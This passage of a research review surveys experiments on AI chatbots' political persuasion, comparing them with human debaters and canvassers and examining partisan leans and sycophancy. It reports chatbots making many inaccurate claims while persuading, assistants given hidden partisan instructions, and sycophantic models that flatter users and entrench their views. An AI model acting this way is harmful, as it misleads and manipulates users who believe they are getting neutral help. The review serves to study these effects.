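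The original article concluded that GPT-4 did much better with personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error behind that conclusion. The direct comparison now gives a P value of 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated advantage of personalization is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher odds. With only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment was too small to show whether tailoring has no effect or a large one.

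The British estimate of 0.4 points is based on far more people and is the better guide, at least for similar conversations. It may be so small because people tell a chatbot what worries them as they talk, so even a chatbot that starts with no information can adapt. GPT-4 had less chance to adapt in the debates, where it wrote one or two sentences at each of three stages. Picking the right argument in advance may matter more when the chatbot can make only a few.

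### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to use facts worked so well that Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. A checkable claim is a factual one, such as "Traffic in Stockholm fell by about a fifth after the city introduced a charge," rather than a value judgment such as "Everyone deserves clean air." They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

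Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness also raised the number of claims, even though nobody had asked for more claims. Overall, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that came from differences in model, training and instructions, and for 75% among commercial models.

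A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It judged 81% of them to be more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Comparison | Claims judged accurate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other instructions | 78% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, other instructions | 70% |
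| GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, told to use facts | 56% |

The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations, it made 5.6 claims on average, and 16% were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not appear to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, and training a model to imitate successful conversations made it 4.9 points more accurate without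 making it less persuasive. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

If chatbots persuade by supplying facts quickly, they should have an advantage over people, who need time to remember facts and type them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that tested this between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and did not know which. The AI was one of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to use facts. The comparison group was an active control.

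The human persuaders included three skilled or experienced groups, who had good reason to try hard because their best performers could win up to £1,000. The researchers found the first group by running a three-week tournament among 1,154 online survey workers and keeping roughly the best tenth. The second group consisted of debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The third group consisted of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

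| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the largest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

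In a fourth experiment, researchers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because general facts about an issue had proved a poor way to get people to act in the petition study.

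Some of the conditions put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. Canvassers who normally talk to people had to type. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as a campaign volunteer answering messages surely would, or start typing until the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of them or the AI.

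In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed the policy proposals, 2,782 rated the proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten). AI's effect in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

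About 14% of AI's effect remained after most of a year, compared with about 40% after a month in the earlier British study. The two figures come from different models and different people, but they suggest that much of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts. The part that lasts suggests that participants weren't just being polite, because someone who moved a slider to please a researcher has little reason to do it again ten months later. Politeness may still explain some of the 11 points that disappeared.

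### Slowing the AI down

The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap between the AI and the debaters. In the first, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

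After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on people's views rose by only about one point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them within the same experiment was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before the coaching. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it averages the AI's results over three experiments.)

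Second, the researchers handicapped some of the chatbots by making them wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit daily to bring the average message length to the target. If a model's messages averaged 61 words in the first half of the experiment and the target was 51, the limit for the second half would be 41.

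With both restrictions in place, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The restricted chatbots were 4.2 points less persuasive than unrestricted ones in the same experiment, although conversations with both ran about the same number of turns. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

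As far as participants could tell, the restrictions mainly made the AI less informative. On 100-point scales, ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned fell by almost 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the chatbots seemed more human.

This fits an older result from debates that Salvi and colleagues arranged, in which GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents and had no clear advantage over them when it lacked personal information about them. When it had that information, it did have an advantage despite its short messages, so length cannot be the only thing that matters.

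### Does the number of claims explain the difference?

The researchers favour the explanation that AI is more persuasive than humans because it fits more checkable claims into a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people on average. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer distinguishable from zero.

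But the restrictions on the AI changed the length of its messages, the speed of its replies and the number of claims all at once, and any of these could have caused the drop. For example, long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less time to think of objections. Neither British study directly tested the effect of the number of claims by varying it while keeping everything else the same.

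One comparison also fits poorly with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. If it did, the restricted AI, which made about 12 claims per conversation, should have kept a lead of perhaps two points over the coached debaters, but it had none. The debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, so they must have made between four and five in all. Perhaps they chose their claims better, or some other skill made up for having fewer. The evidence from the earlier study is also uncertain. Across its eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. In the American comparison of chatbots with campaign videos, an instruction to rely on information made no difference overall.

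Even if claims are the cause, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* doesn't establish how they persuade people. Each claim might shift a person a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, such as a driver who doesn't care about air quality but does care about finding a parking space. Or people might not weigh the claims at all and instead take their number as a sign that the case is strong.

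These possibilities have very different implications for whether people end up better informed, and the results on accuracy are not encouraging. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If people cannot notice false claims while they talk, the accuracy of what they hear depends on whoever built the chatbot and wrote its instructions. Some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

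### Trials in which AI had no advantage

Other experiments found no advantage for AI over people, or for conversation over plain text. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran two trials at ZEW, an economic research institute in Germany, with American participants. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, tried to move everyone toward the middle of a seven-point scale, whichever side they had started on.

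The first trial, with 811 people, was about American support for Ukraine. After six minutes of conversation, 33% had moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of a control group. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 scale points more than in the control group, and some of the effect remained a month later, when Walter asked the question again in a seemingly unrelated survey. But the control group's chatbot was instructed to make people more confident in the opinion they already had, so part of the difference may come from the control group becoming more entrenched.

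The second trial, on immigration, compared three ways of delivering the same arguments, with about 280 people in each group. One group talked with the chatbot, one talked with another participant who would earn a dollar for changing their mind, and one read the arguments as a list. All three groups moved slightly toward the middle on average, and Walter found no significant difference between them. If anything, the list did best. This trial had no control group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. People who gave a slightly careless first answer would therefore tend to move toward the middle even if nothing had persuaded them, so the trial is better evidence of how the three methods compare than of whether any of them worked.

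Within the AI conversations, people moved less when the chatbot used more arguments. This probably doesn't contradict the British findings. Walter had told the chatbot in the first trial to stop only when the person was convinced, and the second trial's chatbot worked the same way. Such a chatbot will use more arguments on people who resist, so their resistance could explain the whole pattern. An argument is also different from a checkable claim. "Immigrants fill jobs that employers cannot fill" is one argument, however many figures support it.

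The tie most likely occurred because the second trial removed AI's main advantage. In the British experiments, the AI could draw on everything it had learned in training, while its human opponents relied on memory and preparation. In the immigration trial, the human persuaders had a list of suitable arguments, and the people who read the text received all of it without talking to anyone. If information is what persuades people, three groups given the same information should be persuaded about equally.

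In the British research, conversation beat text by about three points out of 100, or less than 0.2 on a seven-point scale. With groups of 280, the trial could also easily have failed to detect a difference that small, though it would probably have detected one as large as AI's 8.2-point lead over laypeople.

The findings in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with the British results. In May 2024, the researchers used GPT-4 to try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. One group read a single general message, and another read a message tailored to them. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for a position. With a fourth, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons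 to change. All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.

Part of this fits the idea that information matters more than format. Argyle and colleagues checked the texts and found much the same core arguments in all four groups. There is no obvious reason for a conversation to persuade better than a message if it only repeats the same content, whereas the British chatbots could use the extra turns to add more facts.

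In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments, yet people moved about as far as they did after reading a message full of them. The Canadian chatbots also kept some of their effect when they had to argue without facts or evidence. Several kinds of conversation, and even a short text, seem able to move people by a few points. Large numbers of facts may raise a chatbot's effect to 10 points or more, but the experiments have not yet separated the effect of the facts from that of the length and speed of their delivery.

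## Experiments with assistants that lean one way or agree with the user

A chatbot can affect people's opinions even when nobody has told it to argue a case. It may favour one side in its default responses or in which accurate facts it emphasises, or it may agree with whatever the user already thinks. Researchers have tested each of these behaviours, along with assistants they secretly gave a partisan lean. Participants generally believed they were getting information or help.

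### Default answers about Biden and Trump

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on default responses, conducted before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race. Of 935 registered American voters, 695 exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions told the models to discuss Biden's and Trump's policies, but not to persuade anyone. The other 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions without using AI. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates to show which way they leaned.

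The models' replies favoured Biden whichever candidate the user supported. Among people who talked with a model, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people who started at exactly 50, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Compared with people who only wrote, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

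The study's headline figure, a rise in Biden's lead among the participants from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, sounds larger. The researchers calculated it by counting everyone above 50 as a Biden voter and everyone below 50 as a Trump voter. A person who moved from 50 to 51 therefore added a whole vote to Biden's total, and about a quarter of the neutral group moved toward him.

It is unclear whether the models' slant caused the change. If it did, the most slanted model should have had the largest effect, but this held only for neutral participants. Llama 3, which favoured Biden most, moved them by 7 points, while GPT-4, which favoured him least, had no reliable effect. Among Trump supporters, GPT-4 had the larger effect, moving them by 3.3 points compared with 0.8 for Llama 3. These groups are small, so the pattern may be partly chance, but participants' comments suggest an explanation.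 Some Trump supporters complained about the AI's left-wing views and ended up liking Biden less. Others, who had moved away from Trump, praised the AI for admitting that Biden had done badly on the economy and immigration.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of slant from the effect of learning about the candidates' policies, because the comparison group never talked with a chatbot. Separating them would take a second chatbot instructed to give balanced responses.

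### A larger test with no effect

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, included a balanced chatbot. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants either discussed the proposal with a chatbot for three minutes before answering or answered right away. For each topic, the researchers chose the models that had given the most liberal and the most conservative answers in their earlier tests. They told some of these models only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and others to argue a side.

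When the models behaved naturally, talking with a liberal-leaning model rather than a conservative-leaning one made no detectable difference to people's answers. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, and the plausible range excluded the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. People who talked with either kind of model also answered much like those who had a balanced conversation or none. This second comparison matters because most models lean left in such tests, and comparing them only with each other would not reveal a leftward pull they all shared.

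Telling the same models to argue a side raised their effect by 10.6 percentage points. The participants did not know about this instruction and saw what looked like an ordinary informational chat. So a hidden instruction can make a chatbot about as influential as an openly persuasive one, even if the same model has no measurable influence without it. (The figure is a share of people, not points on a rating scale.)

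Several things could explain why Potter and colleagues found an effect and Aldahoul and colleagues did not. A support-or-oppose question misses small changes, since someone who becomes slightly less hostile to a proposal still opposes it. Three minutes of conversation may also be too short to change a view. Participants typed nothing in 391 of the conversations, although leaving these out hardly changed the result. A model that picks the liberal answer on a questionnaire also may not argue for it when a user asks what a gun-control bill would do.

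### A spoken conversation about feminism

A later experiment did find an effect of default responses. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 people in Britain. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Before and afterwards, participants rated feminism on a scale from "not gone far enough" (0) to "gone too far" (10).

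Without any instruction about which side to take, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", compared with the control group. The effect grew to 0.96 points when the researchers told it to maintain that position. When told to maintain the opposite position, it moved people 0.38 points toward "too far". None of the instructions mentioned persuasion.

The two instructed versions may have differed so much because of how GPT-4o responded to people who disagreed with it. Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify what GPT-4o did in each conversation, and checked a sample by hand. GPT-4o introduced evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. When people disagreed, the "not far enough" version addressed the reasons given by 83% of them, while the "too far" version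 did so for only 25% and more often hedged or changed the subject.

If this pattern is general, a model's slant matters even when an operator assigns it a side, because it will argue better for the side it already leans towards. However, the researchers point out that there may be fewer good, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. They tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Because the control group did not talk with an AI, a balanced chatbot might also have moved people by 0.37 points.

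### Accurate history with a different emphasis

Conversations vary with what each user says, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* by giving people fixed texts. They asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

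Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write either as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction, or from a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate, but they differed in framing, which is what a text emphasizes and how it describes it. For example, a writer can truthfully describe the same strike as workers standing together or as a city brought to a halt.

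Readers then answered questions about present-day issues related to the events, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
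| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts. The conservative framing had a reliable effect only on readers who were already conservative. The difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia was statistically significant for all readers combined but not within any of the three groups, so it is unclear which groups were affected.

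The results show that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different opinions, but they do not show that Wikipedia is the neutral one. The same difference would appear if GPT-4o's default summaries were balanced and Wikipedia's articles on these events leaned slightly to the right. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to produce liberal framing for many similar events, including race riots and protests against unions, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

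In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell called the effects modest and said he had half expected to find none. He thought the experiment had worked because few people know about these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol would probably have had no effect. He also said small effects might build up over many uses of a chatbot, but his team did not test this.

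### Assistants with a partisan lean

People also use AI to help make decisions, and they may be less critical of a collaborator than of a text. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo to use for two tasks. Each assistant had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

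In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the assistant like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative assistant became more favourable than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal assistant became less favourable. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative assistant reduced support in both parties.

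The liberal assistant did not increase support for liberal proposals more than the neutral assistant did, because the neutral assistant also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The neutral assistant may have had a slant that its instructions did not remove. The proposals may also sound attractive once someone explains them, as a law against wildlife trafficking might.

In the other task, participants played a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget, received the assistant's feedback and discussed it before deciding on a final one. The table shows how the average share for each service changed among people whose assistant leaned toward the other party.

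| Service | Democrats with the conservative assistant | Republicans with the liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These changes are sizeable, but participants did not necessarily change their political views. Nearly half of them asked the assistant for its opinion on the budget, and revising an imaginary budget after asking for advice has no consequences, whereas a real mayor would have to defend cutting the police budget by that much.

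The partisan assistants differed from the neutral one in what they talked about, but not noticeably in their persuasive techniques. The conservative assistant stressed security and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one stressed fairness and vulnerable residents. Shu and colleagues did something similar with history, but Fisher and colleagues' assistants were less subtle because their instructions specified which position to take on each topic.

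*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* includes a smaller test that isolates the effect of slant unusually well. Before the main field experiment began, the researchers paid about 2,900 participants to discuss social media with an assistant they had been using for several weeks. Half had an assistant instructed to present social media more positively, and half had one instructed to weigh its benefits and harms. Everyone discussed the same subject with an AI, so the difference between the groups must come from the slant.

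People with the slanted assistant ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, and more than half of that difference (0.10) remained three weeks later. Most other experiments on slanted assistants measured opinions only immediately afterwards. But social media does not divide people along party lines as immigration does, and the researchers had to pay participants to raise the subject.

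### Whether noticing the lean helps

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people with a partisan assistant recognized its bias, but they moved about as far toward its position as those who did not. This seems to conflict with the finding that ChatGPT persuades people less when they see it as politically biased, and with the experiment in which a warning nearly halved a chatbot's effect.

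The studies' designs may explain the difference. In the warning experiment, researchers assigned the warnings at random, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked people at the end whether their assistant had been biased. A participant who received strongly slanted answers would be more likely to notice the slant than one who received mildly slanted answers, but also more likely to be swayed by it. Noticing could therefore protect people to some extent even though those who noticed moved as far as those who didn't. Only about 100 people noticed, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

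Fisher and colleagues found weak signs that people who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected by an assistant's political lean. This held for only some tasks and groups, and these people may differ from others in many other ways.

Some people react against a lean once they see it, as did the Trump supporters who disliked Biden more after talking with a model. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, used chatbots that argued from the values of a political side. It describes participants with extreme views who became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them, but this observation comes from reading the conversations, and the study presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. Moderate participants who were open to other people's arguments seemed the easiest to convince.

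### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence people in a way that a chatbot cannot, because its words become part of the user's own text. Suppose Dana, the voter from the congestion-charge example, begins an email to her councillor with "The charge would", and her email program suggests finishing the sentence with "hurt families who have no other way to get to work". If she accepts, she has made that argument under her own name. She may come to believe it more firmly, or she may have accepted it only to save time.

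Fisher and colleagues reviewed early experiments on automatic suggestions, including a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, and noted that some had found an influence on users and others had not. More recent research, cited by Frantzi and colleagues, found that biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their knowing.

This kind of influence could be hard to detect because someone who rereads her own email a week later may not remember which words the assistant suggested. In a conversation, a user who reads an unwelcome claim in a chatbot's reply knows where it came from.

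### Assistants that agree with the user

Sycophancy has no fixed political direction. An assistant that tells a socialist that rent control works and a libertarian that it fails would leave average opinion unchanged, because the two effects cancel out. But it could push the two people further apart and make each more confident of being right.

There is some evidence that chatbots that agree with users make their views more extreme. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites a 2025 study by Rathje, Ye and colleagues titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which conversations with GPT-4 could weaken political attitudes, but deliberate attempts to strengthen them did not work.

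The findings may conflict because many people have little room to become more extreme. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, 42 Biden supporters but only six Trump supporters remarked that the AI had agreed with them most of the time. Many Biden supporters said the conversation had reinforced their views, yet their average rating did not rise because many had already given Biden all 100 points. A study that measures certainty separately, or recruits people with milder opinions, could find an effect that this one missed.

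The best-known experiments on sycophancy concern personal disputes, not politics. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and then saw an AI response that either affirmed what the user had done or took the view most people would take. In the other, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, made people less inclined to repair the relationship.

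This result may not apply to politics, even though someone who feels entirely in the right about a quarrel with a brother resembles a partisan who sees no merit in the other side. In a private quarrel, the AI gets its facts only from the user, whereas in a dispute about tax policy it has plenty of information about both sides. The user has also probably heard the opposing case on tax policy many times.

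Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy in a political conversation and changes of opinion. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if GPT-4o flattered the user or softened its disagreement so much that the user's view went effectively unchallenged. Participants in such conversations did feel that the AI was closer to their own views, though, and they enjoyed the experience more and found it more persuasive.

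This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. GPT-4o was sycophantic in about nine out of ten conversations, which left few without sycophancy for comparison. The estimate is so imprecise that sycophancy could have moved people by up to half a point on the ten-point scale in either direction, more than GPT-4o's default responses did. The researchers also did not control how sycophantic GPT-4o was. A better test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a blunt version of the same assistant, as the studies of personal disputes did.

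### How the effects compare with open persuasion

Comparisons are fairest within a single experiment, where the participants and questions are the same. Three of the experiments tested a model both with its default behaviour and with instructions to take a side.

| Experiment | Measure | Default | Told to take a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues, feminism | 0–10 scale | 0.37 | 0.96 (same direction), 0.38 (opposite direction) |
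| Shu and colleagues, history | 1–5 scale | 0.10 | 0.21 (same direction), 0.11 (opposite direction) |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, four policies | Share choosing a side | No detectable effect | 10.6 percentage points more than default |

By default, a model had between none and about half of the effect it had when instructed to lean further in the same direction. On a 100-point scale, the default effects would be about 4 points for feminism and 2.5 for history. The openly persuasive chatbots in the British experiments moved people by 8 to 11 points with ordinary instructions.

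The gap between chatbots told to persuade and those that weren't is smaller for presidential candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot in the American election experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Trump supporters moved 2.5 points toward Biden after talking with models that had no instruction to persuade them. The gap may be small because presidential preferences are hard to change. The 2.5 points are also a simple before-and-after change, which may include some drift.

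In the same field experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the slanted conversation about social media. The topics differed, but the participants came from the same pool.

### Why an unnoticed lean could matter more or less

On these figures, an open argument has a larger effect on each person who hears it. A lean that users don't notice could still have a larger total effect, because it can reach people who would never sit through an argument. A lean that moved people by one point and reached 20% of the electorate would shift average opinion as much as a conversation that moved people by 10 points and reached 2%.

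On Zaller's account, a lean is also harder to resist, because people may not notice that it conflicts with their views. A conservative reader would find much less to object to in a historical summary that describes strikers sympathetically than in a chatbot's argument for a candidate. Open campaigns also tend to have opponents who can answer them. But many popular models lean in the same direction, so switching between them may not expose a user to the other side.

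But each of these advantages has a weakness. Users overlook a lean only if it is mild, and mild leans had little or no effect. A lean also reaches people only when they ask about a relevant subject, and the assistant that inserted arguments into other conversations for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's views. Small effects may accumulate, but users also hear from friends, newspapers and the other party, which could offset them.

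The experiments with the clearest effects used topics that participants knew little about, such as a 1919 strike or covenant marriage. Opinions on unfamiliar topics are easy to change but seldom decide how anyone votes for president. They matter more in votes on local ballot measures, where a chatbot's summary may be the only explanation some people read.

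## Experiments on whether AI conversations improve understanding of political opponents

Several research teams have tested whether chatbots can improve relations between political opponents or help them understand each other. In some experiments the chatbot plays a member of the other party. In others it argues with users while responding attentively to what they say, or helps people who disagree interact with each other. Most experiments measure how warmly people feel toward their opponents afterwards, but few test whether people have a more accurate idea of what those opponents think.

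### Talking with a chatbot that plays the other party

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) call a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other party "synthetic contact". They build on decades of research showing that good experiences with members of another group tend to reduce prejudice against it. Partisans seldom seek out such experiences, so the researchers first tested whether people would mind talking to a chatbot less than talking to a person.

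Researchers asked 608 Americans to choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and time spent thinking about their own death. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the time spent thinking about death until the participant found the two options about equally unpleasant. Participants had to go through with their final choice, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when the opponent was human and 5.06 minutes when the opponent was an AI.

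These averages probably exaggerate how much a typical partisan dreads the other side. The size of the reported effect implies a standard deviation of more than 13 minutes, so a minority with a very strong aversion must have raised the averages. In a later study by the same team, 61% of people who had only chatted about pets chose three minutes with a real opponent over three minutes of reflection.

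In one experiment, 500 people, about half from each party, spent ten minutes talking with a version of GPT-4o instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Their task was to find out how that party thinks about environmental policy. Before and after the conversation, they guessed how a typical member would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5. Their guesses became 0.39 points more accurate, an effect of 0.46 standard deviations. Their warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100, and it rose more among people whose guesses had improved more.

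This study had no control group, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from answering the same questions a second time after ten minutes of thinking about them. The evidence on warmth is better, because the next experiment included two comparison groups. In it, 679 Democrats either talked with a Republican chatbot, debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot that avoided politics, or played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. Chatting with a polite AI or spending ten minutes pleasantly can't explain that difference.

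Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their warmer feelings. They gave 1,069 Democrats and Republicans a five-minute chat, either about immigration with a chatbot representing the other party or about cats and dogs. Everyone then chose between a real three-minute conversation with someone from the other party and three minutes of reflecting on death. 67% chose the conversation after the political chat, compared with 61% after the chat about pets.

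Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. In the last experiment, 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat, and those who talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 9.8 points higher than the control group did. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Averages are a poor guide here because many people rated Republicans at or near 0. A method based on the ranking of answers suggests that about a fifth of the effect survived. Since the effect may be mostly gone after a week, it is misleading to compare the 4.3-point rise in the earlier study to reversing eight years of growing partisan animosity, as the researchers do.

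### Why an exaggerated opponent still corrected people's beliefs

A simulated opponent can mislead people if it misrepresents the group it stands for. When Lira Luttges and colleagues asked these chatbots the same six questions about the environment, each gave more extreme answers than the partisans it represented.

| Party | Real members' average (1–5) | Chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 |
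| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 |

The chatbots' positions were 1.5 points apart, compared with 0.4 for the real parties. Democrats still learned a lot from the Republican chatbot because their own estimates of Republicans' views were even less accurate. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. A Democrat who guessed 2.2, for example, would be about 1.5 points below the real Republican average. Adopting the chatbot's position of 3.1 as her estimate would reduce her error to about 0.6.

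Republicans had less to learn, since their average guess about Democrats was wrong by only 0.24 standard deviations. The Democratic chatbot was wrong by 0.56, so copying it should have made their average guess worse. But their accuracy improved by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for Democrats. A likely reason is that an average can be right when the individual guesses behind it are wrong. If one Republican guesses 3.2 and another guesses 5, their average of 4.1 is almost exactly right, but both would get closer to the truth by moving to the chatbot's 4.58.

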